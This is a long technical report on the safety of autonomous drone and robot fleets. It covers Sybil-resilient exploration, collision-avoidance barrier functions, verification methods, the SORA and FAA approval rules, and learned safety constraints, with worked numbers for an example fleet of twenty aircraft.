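*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of eight drones mapping buildings, forests and tunnels. One compromised drone invented teammates and sent false maps in their names. With eight invented teammates and no defence, the honest drones explored as little as 75.1% of the space on average, and a search team could miss a trapped person in the rest. When the drones ignored any teammate that none of them had confirmed was physically present, they explored 99.5%.

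With no attacker, this check raised the time to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds. Over 2,350 missions with various defences, an honest drone wrongly rejected another only twice. Two compromised drones working together still left false data in the maps, probably by confirming each other's false reports. The simulation also gave every drone its exact position, and the compromised drone never sent false data under its own identity.

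*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from real machines, though on the ground. Eight small wheeled robots had to agree on a heading. Five were honest, and three were compromised and posed as nine robots. Each honest robot measured physical features of the radio signals it received, which gave a noisy clue to whether each sender was genuine. It ignored each sender until the clues added up to strong evidence that the sender was genuine.

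Kaminsky and colleagues ran the measurements from 35 trials through both their method and an older one. Their method never accepted a compromised sender, and the robots always settled on a heading within the range of the honest starting headings. The older method accepted about 70 bad messages per trial before it excluded the senders, and the final heading was outside that range every time. With no failures in 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, but there were also no failures in simulations with as many as 500 honest and 500 malicious robots.

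However, the robots needed about 40 measurements per link before they had sorted every sender correctly. At one measurement a second, an aircraft in the example fleet would be untrusted for 40 seconds after each battery change. The technician changes a battery every minute, so an untrusted aircraft would be in the air about two-thirds of the time. The fleet could keep each aircraft's record through the change, but someone might have tampered with it while it was on the ground.

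### Flying near an untrusted neighbour

When a neighbour is untrusted, an aircraft has to make the whole correction itself. Let $v$ be its speed towards the neighbour and $w$ the fastest the neighbour might approach. The ordinary barrier constraint limits how fast the gap may close, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D^2)}{2d} - w,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them and $D$ is the minimum distance. $D$ also has to grow, because the filter now depends on a camera instead of the neighbour's own report. For the example fleet, it could rise from 5 to 10 metres.

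The right $w$ depends on what is wrong with the neighbour. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) distinguishes adversarial neighbours, which move head-on towards a robot, from uncooperative ones, which move in some arbitrary direction. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a distance of 20 metres, the limits are:

| Neighbour | Permitted speed towards it |
|---|---|
| Trusted, does half the correction | 2.3 m/s |
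| Faulty, drifting closer at a steady 2 m/s | 1.75 m/s |
| Hijacked, could approach at 15 m/s | −11.25 m/s (retreat) |

An aircraft would have to be about 62 metres from a hijacked neighbour to hover without retreating, so one hijacked aircraft would clear the others from a circle of about 1.2 hectares around it.

Each aircraft could take full responsibility for avoiding a collision and treat its neighbour as stationary. According to *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020), a defensive rule of this kind doesn't guarantee that vehicles will avoid a collision, even if they all follow it. In the earlier case of two aircraft 20 metres apart, the rule would let each fly toward the other at the full 4.7 m/s, so the gap would close at 9.4 m/s.

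*Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) loosens the constraint as trust in a neighbour grows. This saves space, but a hijacked aircraft could fly normally until the others let it come close. Trust could reasonably affect how quickly aircraft may approach each other, but it should never reduce the minimum distance between them.

The other aircraft in the swarm cannot stop a hijacked one from flying at a technician. They can only keep out of its way, so the crew's protection depends on the hijacked aircraft's own monitor and on physical shelter, such as a roof or net over the work area.

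### The builder's way in

Builders often want a way to take control of an aircraft remotely in case the normal controls fail. If a software fault made an aircraft ignore its operator, a builder with full access might be able to land it before it hurt anyone. But a thief with the builder's key or a builder with a grudge could also take over the aircraft. Kaminsky and colleagues note that security testers have already gained full control of several commercial Unitree robots.

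Full access would let builders send commands that the designers left out, which a rescue may need because nobody can foresee every fault. But such rescues are rarely fast enough. If a builder needs 30 seconds to log in and find the problem, an aircraft at top speed will fly 450 metres in that time. Changing software in flight could also introduce a new bug into all twenty aircraft at once.

A safer compromise is to allow remote rescue but limit it to the fallback actions, such as holding position or landing on a reserved pad. The two operators and the technician can each already order a hold alone. For anything else, the aircraft could require signatures from any two of the three, so that one stolen key would not be enough and the crew could still act if one of them were injured. Full access would work only with the motors physically disconnected.

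The operators also need to know that the rescue access exists, and their screen should show an alarm whenever anyone uses it. If the builders keep it secret, the operators can't tell a rescue from a hijacking and may try to block the command to land the aircraft.

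## Showing that the constraints hold

After engineers write a constraint and build a filter to enforce it, they have to show that the fleet obeys it. They can prove this mathematically, check it exhaustively by computer, search for failures in simulation, or fly the aircraft. The first three methods use a model, a simplified description of the fleet. Flight tests use the real aircraft, but they cover only the conditions on the day of the test.

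### What each method proves

In theorem proving, an engineer writes the rules of motion and the constraint as mathematics, and a program checks every step of the proof. The result covers every case. For the example fleet, a proof could show that an aircraft obeying the speed condition always stops at least 10 metres from a person standing still, at any speed up to 15 m/s. If every aircraft follows the same rule, one proof can cover any number of them. Theorem proving requires skilled labour, and more of it as the model becomes more detailed.

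A proof applies only to the aircraft in the model, so it can be correct even if a real aircraft hits someone. If a tailwind reduces the braking from 5 m/s² to 4, the stopping distance from top speed rises from 30 metres to 35.6. An aircraft that reacts 40 metres from the technician would then stop 4.4 metres away by calculation, but the position errors can total 8 metres, so it could hit the technician.

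A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can get into. Suppose each aircraft is always in one of ten modes: motors disconnected, connected, armed, climbing, on task, hovering, returning, landing, out of contact or shut down. Four aircraft have 10,000 joint states, which is easy to check. Twenty have

$$10^{20} = 100{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000,$$

and a computer checking a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years.

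If the aircraft are interchangeable, the checker only has to track how many are in each mode, which leaves about 10 million combinations. This shortcut fails once each aircraft has its own landing pad or return altitude. Engineers can also check one aircraft at a time, assuming the others behave as a contract describes, and then check separately that they do.

A model checker lists the steps that led to any violation it finds, so it is well suited to errors in mode logic. If it had been given a model of the drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor that included the tow line, it could have produced the sequence "under tow, lock disabled, autonomy on, engine driving".

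Reachability analysis deals with quantities that vary continuously, such as position. It calculates all the states a vehicle could occupy within a given time, called the reachable set, and checks whether any of them is forbidden. The most precise methods divide the possible states into a grid. With three position and three velocity coordinates and 100 grid points for each, one aircraft needs 10¹² points and two need 10²⁴. Enclosing each aircraft's reachable set in a box takes far less computation. A box is described by twelve numbers, an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate, and checking every pair among twenty aircraft for overlap takes only 190 checks. But a box includes states the aircraft can't reach, so it causes false alarms.

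Engineers can also search for failures by running thousands of simulated flights, using each flight's temporal-logic score to guide the search. If a flight passes the 10-metre rule by 2.5 metres, the program slightly changes the wind or the technician's path and keeps the changes that shrink the margin. One failure proves that the simulated fleet is unsafe, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the search tries only a tiny share of the possible scenarios, and that share shrinks with every aircraft added.

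Flight tests reveal problems that the model left out. *A New Air Traffic Control*, by Audronis and Abramovitz, describes tests in which their company's software controlled up to six drones of different makes. The software checked the other drones' positions before sending each new waypoint. With one common type of autopilot, sending a waypoint took less than a quarter of a second at the start of a two-drone mission but nearly 25 seconds by about the sixteenth phase. A technician can walk 37 metres in 25 seconds, so a check made before sending could be badly out of date by the time the drone moved.

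Audronis and Abramovitz reported no collisions in any test. They also found that drones of the same make and model could behave differently if they ran different firmware versions, so a test result may not hold after an update.

| Method | What it shows | What it examines | Cost as drones are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | The rule holds in every case | Equations of motion | Little, if all follow the same rule |
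| Model checking | No sequence of steps breaks the rule | A finite list of modes | Multiplies with each drone, unless a shortcut applies |
| Reachability analysis | No reachable state is forbidden, up to a time limit | Equations with error bounds | Multiplies for grids; grows with the number of pairs for boxes |
| Search in simulation | A failure exists, if it finds one | A simulator | Each run costs more, and there are far more scenarios |
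| Flight tests | What happened on those flights | The real aircraft | More aircraft, crew and airspace, and more people at risk |

### Eight drones that check for collisions in flight

Outdoor tests of swarms are rare. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* includes a survey of 330 papers on swarm control, verification and task management from four conferences over five years. Only 8% reported an outdoor experiment, and only 1%, about three papers, described flying more than three aircraft.

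Grant Phillips, Hoang-Dung Tran and Justin Bradley, who made the survey, used reachability analysis on eight small quadcopters in flight. Every half second, each drone did the following:

1. It took its estimated position and velocity, allowed for GPS error, and calculated a box that should contain it for the next 4 seconds.
2. It broadcast the box, with the time at which the box would expire.
3. When it received another drone's box, it discarded the box if it had expired. Otherwise it checked whether the box overlapped its own.
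4. If the boxes overlapped, it braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

At the drones' top speed of 10 m/s, the box was at least 43 metres long, which covered 40 metres of travel and 1.5 metres of position error at each end. The software started with a crude box and refined it for as long as it had time. A crude box can overlap a neighbour's even when the refined one does not. In one comparison, the software predicted a collision when limited to 1 millisecond of calculation, but not when allowed 50 milliseconds.

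Phillips and colleagues tested the system by sending all the drones to the same point at the same height, as a faulty swarm planner might. The tests included 140 vehicle flights, among them six swarm flights with all eight drones. The team reports that the drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact.

If those were 140 independent trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence. But drones that fly together share the same weather, software and bad command. If only the six swarm flights count as independent, the miss rate could be as high as 39%.

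### Late and lost messages

Each check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, including 300 to 500 for the radio broadcast. Calculating a box took about 5 milliseconds, and comparing two boxes took less than one. The paper estimates the largest possible swarm at 3,968 drones, based on computing times alone. The slower comparisons in its second round of flights would reduce that to about 630, but the radio network would fail before the swarm reached either size.

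The longest broadcast took 2.8 seconds, which left 1.2 of the 4 seconds the box covered. An aircraft from the example fleet flying at 15 m/s travels 18 metres in those 1.2 seconds but needs 22.5 metres to brake.

The drones also received only about 60% of the messages they should have. Phillips and colleagues call this dangerously high loss for a safety-critical system. Their remedy is to send boxes often enough that five should arrive before any collision. If losses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

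$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%.$$

They then calculate the longest acceptable interval between messages as $(\tau_b + T)/4$, where $T$ is how far ahead the box looks (4 seconds) and $\tau_b$ is the broadcast delay. The plus sign looks like a mistake. The delay uses up part of the 4 seconds, so it should be subtracted, as the paper's earlier equations also imply. With a typical delay of half a second, the corrected limit is 0.875 seconds, so the team's half-second interval is short enough. With the longest delay, the limit drops to 0.3 seconds and that interval is too long.

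The fifth message must also arrive early enough for the aircraft to brake. In the example fleet, an aircraft at top speed must start braking at least 1.5 seconds before a collision. If warnings are sent every half second and take half a second to arrive, five can reach it by then, and it would miss all five in about one encounter in 100. If only one of the two aircraft receives a warning, it stops and hovers in the other's path.

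A drone in this design carries on if it hears nothing. Slowing down when a neighbour goes silent would be safer, but with losses this high the drone would slow down too often. A drone with 19 neighbours would have missed the last five messages from at least one of them about 18% of the time. A better radio is more promising, although Phillips and colleagues warn that the more capable ones use enough power to shorten flights severely.

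Field data also exposed a fault in the software. The drones were supposed to spend no more than 5 milliseconds calculating a box, but some took 16 because the program began another round of refinement whenever any time was left. The team fixed this by predicting how long the next round would take. The earlier simulations had not shown the message problems, because their simulated radio lost no messages and had no delay.

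The result doesn't carry over directly to people, because the drones checked only for one another and a technician doesn't broadcast a box. An aircraft could calculate a box for a person it has detected. Someone can walk 6 metres in 4 seconds, so with the 5-metre position error the box would extend 11 metres in every direction. For someone running at 5 m/s, it would extend 25 metres.

The boxes are also based on the simple assumption that each drone keeps its current velocity. A hovering drone that suddenly accelerates at 5 m/s² moves 10 metres in two seconds and may leave the box it last broadcast. Sending a new box every half second reduces this problem only if the other drones receive it.

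### How much flying would be enough

Suppose the team wants to show by flying alone that an aircraft crashes less than once in 10⁷ hours. If the true rate is $r$ per hour, the chance of flying $t$ hours without a crash is $e^{-rt}$. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when $r = 10^{-7}$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 3 \times 10^7 \text{ hours.}$$

A hundred drones flying day and night would need 34 years. A single crash would raise that to about 54 years. These figures are for a rate per aircraft, but the hazard table sets some limits at 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation for the whole fleet of twenty. A hundred drones make only five such fleets, so supporting one of those limits by flight testing alone would take about 680 years.

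Even those hours would be weaker evidence than they seem, because hours flown by drones with the same software aren't independent. When the clocks change, for example, a hundred drones provide one test of how the software handles it, not a hundred. Software updates also make earlier hours less relevant. If the builders release new software every six months, a hundred drones can collect only about 440,000 hours on each version. With no crashes, that supports a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 70 times too high.

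Splitting the claim into one about the planner and one about the monitor makes it practical to test. About 30,000 flight hours without a dangerous planner fault would support a fault rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a hundred drones can fly that in 12.5 days. If the monitor then catches all of 3,000 injected faults, that would support a miss rate below 10⁻³. The combined rate is then below 10⁻⁷ per hour, by the same reasoning as in the Mälardalen model.

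As in that model, the multiplication assumes that the injected faults are representative and that the planner and monitor fail independently. Confidence in the combined claim is also lower than in either half, since each half has a 5% chance of being wrong. Still, this gives much better evidence than waiting for a crash, because engineers can examine each assumption.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and continues until evidence supports each one directly. For the technician's hands, part of it might read:

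- No propeller injures the technician more than once in a million hours.
  - No motor can turn while the arming plug is out. *Evidence: circuit diagram and tests on every aircraft.*
  - The technician removes the plug before touching the aircraft. *Evidence: a latch that holds the battery in place until the plug is out.*
  - The latch works after heavy use. *Evidence: wear tests and inspection records.*

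This shows a reviewer where the argument has little evidence behind it. The technician makes 60 battery changes an hour among twenty aircraft, or about three per aircraft. If the wear tests covered 5,000 changes, they would therefore cover each aircraft's latch for about 1,700 hours of flying. The fleet as a whole would pass 5,000 changes in 84 hours, when each latch had been through only about 250.

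A team can write a safety argument without honestly looking for dangers. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A drone team can guard against this by paying somebody outside the project to look for reasons why the fleet is unsafe.

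The evidence should be strongest for the parts that people's lives depend on. Giacomossi and colleagues use design assurance levels, which civil aviation uses to set how rigorously engineers must develop a component. Their monitor is at level B and their swarm planner is at level D, which is much less demanding. This is sensible because the monitor is supposed to contain the planner's mistakes.

They also claim that navigation will fail completely only about once in 10⁸ hours, because two independent channels would have to fail together and each fails once in 10⁴ hours. If 1% of channel failures had a cause that affected both channels, such as a shared antenna cable, navigation would fail completely about once in 10⁶ hours, which is ten times their target rate for an uncontrolled crash. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the channels are independent before accepting the 10⁸-hour estimate.

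### What European approvers ask for

Many aviation authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, to decide whether an operation is safe enough. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, publishes it. The current edition is 2.5, and JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out its ten steps. In outline, an applicant:

1. describes the operation;
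2. works out a ground risk class from the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below;
3. works out an air risk class from the chance of meeting crewed aircraft;
4. combines them into an assurance level from I to VI;
5. shows that the aircraft will stay inside its area;
6. provides evidence for up to 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as design, maintenance, training and human error.

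The resulting documents form a "comprehensive safety portfolio", which works much like a safety case. If the evidence isn't good enough, the applicant has to produce more or change the design or the operation. Changing the operation, for example by flying over fewer people, may be easier than proving that the software is better.

SORA's target of less than one death on the ground per million hours covers only people who are not involved in the operation. A footnote says that the risk to involved people is "not included and should be mitigated appropriately", and that they should accept it by informed consent. A site closed to everyone but the crew therefore has a very low ground risk under SORA, even if a technician spends the day beside live propellers.

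The method can apply to several drones at once, but applicants must solve much of the swarm problem themselves. For drones flying relative to one another, as in a light show, JARUS recommends examining failures that share a common cause and agreeing any changes to the method with the authority. JARUS expects operators to have their own way of keeping their drones apart, and leaves collisions between drones to future editions. The method does not cover dangerous cargo such as weapons.

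If the target applies to each aircraft's flying hours, a fleet of twenty that barely met it would kill someone, on average, once in every 50,000 hours that the fleet operates. The example fleet's limit for an aircraft falling on a passer-by is 200 times stricter.

EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) brought SORA 2.5 into the European Union's guidance. National authorities then had to move applicants from the old edition to the new one. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, has accepted only the new edition for new applications since 31 March 2026, but says existing permits based on the old edition remain valid until they expire.

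### One pilot and many drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun to waive Part 107's limit of one drone per pilot for drones that do ordinary work. In *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, written for the drone maker Skydio, Player and Stoltz report that the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and the FAA has since created a quicker process for public safety organisations. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, can have one pilot fly up to six.

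The example fleet has ten aircraft for each operator, more than either of those approvals allows. Light-show companies have waivers for hundreds of aircraft per operator, but only on preplanned paths. The fleet's designers would have to give the FAA evidence that neither the holders of those approvals nor the light-show companies needed to provide.

Some of that evidence may come from FAA-funded work. Ljungren and McLaughlin describe the safety process behind a project on small crews flying many drones out of sight. The process identifies which tasks the software must take over.

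The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace many individual waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight with standing rules. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), operators with a permit would face limits on aircraft weight, fleet size and the population density of the areas they fly over. Each company would also have to name a supervisor responsible for overall safety and adequate training (Autonomy Global, 2025). The supervisor's duties could help the crew, but the rule is still under review and the limits could change.

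European operators normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment such as SORA, as there is no simple numerical requirement to meet. NEDO (2025), a report from Japan's industrial research agency, covers separate discussions of the subject at EASA, the UK regulator, the UN's aviation body ICAO and JARUS. An applicant should therefore talk to the authority before designing the control room.

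### Weapons and machinery

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last fully revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people whom commanders did not intend to target, such as a drone's own crew. But the directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not have applied to an unarmed drone boat that capsized its towboat.

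A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. That put the deadline in early September. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists assurance as one of the memorandum's four pillars, meaning that AI systems should be reliable, robust and controllable. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update. Anyone building an armed fleet should check which version of the policy is in force.

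The update also matters because targeting doctrine has changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the human's role shrinks to a veto, tests must show that operators can use it in time.

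The EU Machinery Regulation, due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, is much better for the people who build and repair machines. Its definition of an operator includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and the regulation also protects anyone in the danger zone. Manufacturers must assess the risks to all these people. Some safety functions that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour also need an outside assessment.

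EU machinery law would cover a fleet of civil ground robots. For civil drones, the EU's aviation rules cover the hazards of flight, and machinery law covers other hazards, such as a propeller that starts during a repair. Machinery law excludes machines built specially for the military or police and machines made for temporary research use in laboratories, so it doesn't cover some of the builders most at risk.

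| Rules | Whom they mainly protect | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| SORA 2.5 | People who are not involved | The crew, apart from a call for consent and suitable precautions |
| US Part 107 | Passers-by | Participants, who receive a briefing |
| Proposed US Part 108 | People below and other aircraft | Depends on the final text |
| Directive 3000.09 | Anyone whom commanders did not mean to target, including their own troops | Unarmed vehicles |
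| EU Machinery Regulation | Operators, maintenance staff and others nearby | Flight hazards, military machines, some research machines |

Workplace safety law fills part of the gap, because employers have a general duty to protect their staff, but it seldom has rules specific to swarms. A fleet can therefore have flight approval without any outside check on the risk it poses to its technician. The team should include the crew in its safety case whether or not the aviation authority asks it to.

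### Evidence for the example fleet

Before the fleet flies near people, its team should have at least this:

| Claim | Evidence | Enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stop 10 metres from a person | Machine-checked proof, plus braking tests in the worst permitted wind | The proof uses the longest stop measured in 299 tests |
| No sequence of commands starts a motor beside the technician | Model check of every mode, including battery changes and lost contact | The checker finds no violation, and the crew confirm that the model matches their work |
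| Warnings arrive in time | Delay and loss measured on the site with all twenty aircraft transmitting | The aircraft can still stop after the longest delay and the longest run of losses measured |
| The filter copes with people who move | Search in simulation with walkers, runners and the measured radio losses | The team can explain and correct every failure it finds |
| The cameras detect people | Trials with people crouching, partly hidden and in poor light | 150 independent detections in a row for each condition |
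| The monitor catches dangerous faults | Injected faults on the real hardware | 3,000 in a row, with a claim no stronger than that supports |
| Twenty aircraft can fall back together | Radio cut to the whole fleet, with nobody on the site | 59 tests in a row without a conflict |
| The crew know and accept the remaining risk | Briefings, written consent and practice with each stop command | Every crew member can refuse a flight without losing pay |

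With 299 braking tests, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops in the same conditions would be longer than the longest one measured. The 59 fallback tests support a failure rate below 5%. That limit is far above 10⁻⁷, so people must stay off the landing pads during every mass return.

The team should also record which software and hardware versions each piece of evidence covers. A new camera model requires repeating the detection trials, and a change to the radio requires measuring the delays again and rerunning the simulations. If nobody can tell which rows an update affects, the fleet should go back to flying over an empty site until the team has repeated the tests for every row.

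## Constraints that are learned, and planners that use language models

Engineers can write a safety constraint by hand or have a computer fit one to data from simulated collisions, recorded flights or the fleet's own measurements. Fitting helps when the vehicles move in such complicated ways, or have so many neighbours, that nobody can write a good formula. In some fleets, a language model chooses the tasks, and the safety constraints have to hold even when the model is wrong.

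### Neural barrier functions

The handwritten barrier function $h = d^2 - 10^2$ is negative only outside the safe set. A neural barrier function does the same job, but a neural network calculates its value. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, describe a training method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that repeats four steps:

1. Eight simulated robots head for their goals under the current control policy, the program that turns each robot's observations into commands.
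2. The software labels a state unsafe if the robot is colliding, and safe if the robot then avoids collisions for a set time, usually about one second. It leaves other states unlabelled.
3. Training adjusts the barrier network so that its value is positive in safe states, negative in unsafe ones, and falls no faster than the barrier condition allows.
4. A safety filter uses the network to correct commands, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected commands.

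Each robot's barrier depends only on neighbours within sensing range, and a neighbour's influence falls to zero at the edge of that range. One network can therefore work for a fleet of any size. Zhang and colleagues prove that the barrier protects any number of robots if it meets the barrier condition in every state and never classifies a collision as safe. Training samples only some states, so it produces a candidate barrier without proving that it meets these requirements.

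The trained robots fly without the filter, which would need a central computer to correct all their commands together. If the policy imitates the filter badly, nothing else corrects its commands.

The look-ahead time in step 2 also matters. Suppose an aircraft in the example fleet flies at 15 m/s towards a technician 30 metres away. It brakes after the usual half-second delay and is still about 16 metres away after one second, so software with a one-second look-ahead would label the starting state safe. But the aircraft needs all 30 metres to stop. This fleet would need a look-ahead of at least 3.5 seconds, the time the aircraft takes to stop.

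GCBF+ requires equations for how the robots move. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, remove that requirement with a method called DGPPO. Its barrier value is the worst constraint value that lies ahead if the robot keeps following its current policy:

$$V(x_0) = \max_{k \ge 0} c(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps and $c$ is positive when the robot breaks the constraint. For the 10-metre rule, $c = 10 - d$. If an aircraft's closest future approach is 12 metres, $V$ is −2 and the starting state is safe. If it is 7 metres, $V$ is 3 and the state is unsafe. The network learns these values from simulated runs. In one task, the safety rate fell by about 15% when the team used $c$ itself as the barrier instead of learning $V$.

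The guarantee again depends on the condition holding in every state, which Zhang and colleagues say is hard to achieve with learning.

### A limit on average cost

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in simulation and changes in whatever way raises its reward. The constrained version also counts a cost for each harmful event and limits the expected total:

$$\text{maximise } E[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\text{cost}] \le L.$$

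The most popular method multiplies the cost by a factor and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the factor while the average cost is above the limit $L$ and lowers it while the average is below $L$. Even if training succeeds, this guarantees only that the average cost stays within the limit.

Suppose the example fleet's designers assign a cost of 1 to a brief, harmless breach of the 10-metre distance and 1,000 to a severe injury, and set a cost limit of 1 per hour.

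| Planner | What happens | Average cost per hour | Severe injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One harmless breach every hour | 1 | 0 |
| B | One severe injury every 1,000 hours and no other breaches | 1 | 10⁻³ |

Both planners meet the limit, but drones using planner B hit people 10,000 times as often as the hazard table allows for collisions with operators.

Raising the penalty for an injury to 10 million would close the gap in theory, but training can't measure the penalty when injuries are so rare. A planner that injures somebody once in a million hours has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 simulated hours without an injury. Its measured penalty would then be zero, so training wouldn't correct it.

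The designers could instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of hours. Planner B's ten worst hours in a thousand include one injury and have an average cost of 100, so B would fail. This limit also works only if the injury shows up in the simulation.

A limit of zero is stricter, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are almost always zero. DGPPO applies this idea to the barrier condition. If $C$ is the amount by which a command breaks the condition, and is negative when the condition holds with room to spare, a limit on the average of $C$ would let states where the condition holds cancel out states where it is broken. For example, nine states at −1 and one at +9 average zero. DGPPO therefore penalises $\max(0, C)$, which averages 0.9 for the same ten states.

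Zhang and colleagues cite research in which the usual multiplier method trained unstably or settled on poor policies when the limit was zero. They saw similar problems with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a well-known version for several robots. Its published code barely changes the multiplier during training. When they let the multiplier change faster, the task cost and the safety rate fluctuated sharply. DGPPO kept close to 100% of robots safe with the same settings in every task, but it was tested only in simulation, mostly with teams of three and never more than seven.

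### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

A computer can also infer a constraint from what skilled pilots do and avoid in recorded flights. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) cites a 2020 method that learns barrier functions from expert demonstrations. Such methods typically give the recorded states positive values and states just beyond them negative ones. Other methods look for a rule that would explain why a pilot passed up a faster route.

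Suppose a pilot takes the 75-second detour around the technician in 40 recordings, although the direct route takes 60 seconds. The software can infer that something rules out the direct route. But if the technician stood beside the van every time, the recordings don't show whether the rule is about people or vans. An aircraft that had learned to avoid vans might fly straight at a technician standing in the open. The team could prevent this mistake by recording flights with the van and the technician in different places.

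A learned barrier has a mathematical guarantee only if the recordings cover the safe set closely and the network's values can't change sharply between them. Otherwise, the guarantee is statistical. If the closest approach in 299 flights was 12 metres, the chance that the same pilot comes closer on the next flight, in the same conditions, is about 1 in 300. This measures how the pilot usually flies, which may not be safe. If the pilot has often passed 6 metres from people without hitting them, a barrier learned from those flights will let the fleet do the same.

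### Margins adjusted in operation

A fleet can also adjust its safety margin in flight, using the errors in its own predictions. Suppose each aircraft predicts where the technician will be in one second, then compares the prediction with what its camera detects a second later. Conformal prediction, which can produce a set of possible labels for an object, can also turn these errors into a margin. The software sorts $n$ past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

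$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a larger error and the brackets mean "round up". With 199 past approaches and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 190. If the 190th error is 1.4 metres, the aircraft adds 1.4 metres to its distance, and the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger.

This method doesn't require a theory of how people walk, but it assumes that the next approach will be like the recorded ones. Lower failure rates also require far more data. For a failure chance of one in ten million per approach, the team would need at least 9,999,999 recorded approaches.

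The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of approaches happen at dusk and all the large errors occur then, the margin is too small in half of the dusk approaches. The team can calculate a separate margin for dusk if it has enough recordings.

The software can keep updating the margin as conditions change. To aim for a 5% failure rate, it could add 0.95 metres whenever an error exceeds the margin and subtract 0.05 metres whenever one doesn't. One increase then offsets nineteen decreases, so the long-run failure rate is about 5%, even if people begin to walk differently. But the margin grows only after it has been too small. At ten checks a second, it would also shrink by 5 metres in ten seconds without a failure, so it needs a fixed minimum.

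A sudden increase in the minimum distance can also cause trouble. Suppose an aircraft is 10.5 metres from the technician when its position becomes less certain and the minimum distance grows from 10 metres to 15. The aircraft is now outside the safe set, and the simple filter makes it retreat at about 2.7 m/s. If GPS interference is the cause, every aircraft near a person may retreat at once. It is safer to slow the fleet when position quality starts to fall, before the distance has to change.

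### Experiments with many robots

Researchers have since applied these methods to other kinds of fleet. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So and colleagues, 2026) uses DGPPO to train teams of small drones that carry a load on cables. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends GCBF+ to ground robots that move in different ways, such as cars and robots that can slide sideways.

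| Experiment | Robots in training | Most robots in simulated tests | Safety rate | Real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GCBF+) | 8 | 1,024 | Over 80% with more than 1,000 robots | Up to 8 quadcopters |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 to 5 | 8 | 76.2% with five drones | Teams of 3 to 6 quadcopters |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | 128 | 98.9% with 128 robots | 5 wheeled robots |

The safety rate is the share of robots that break no safety rule during a run. The three rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed in crowding and safety rules. A drone in the cable team, for instance, also counts as unsafe if it strays too far from its place around the load.

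An 80% rate with 1,024 robots means that about 200 of them collided, though that test was deliberately crowded. In less crowded simulations with simpler motion and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the GCBF+ robots reached their goals without colliding. As crowding increased, fewer robots arrived, probably because more of them became deadlocked.

In the GCBF+ flight tests, six quadcopters weighing about 30 grams each swapped places across a circle. None collided in 32 trials, and all eight trials with added fixed obstacles succeeded. With so few trials, the true failure rates could be as high as 9% and 31%, respectively. Base stations around the room tracked the drones, and a laptop calculated their commands and simulated their obstacle sensors, so the tests are weak evidence of how well such drones would detect a person.

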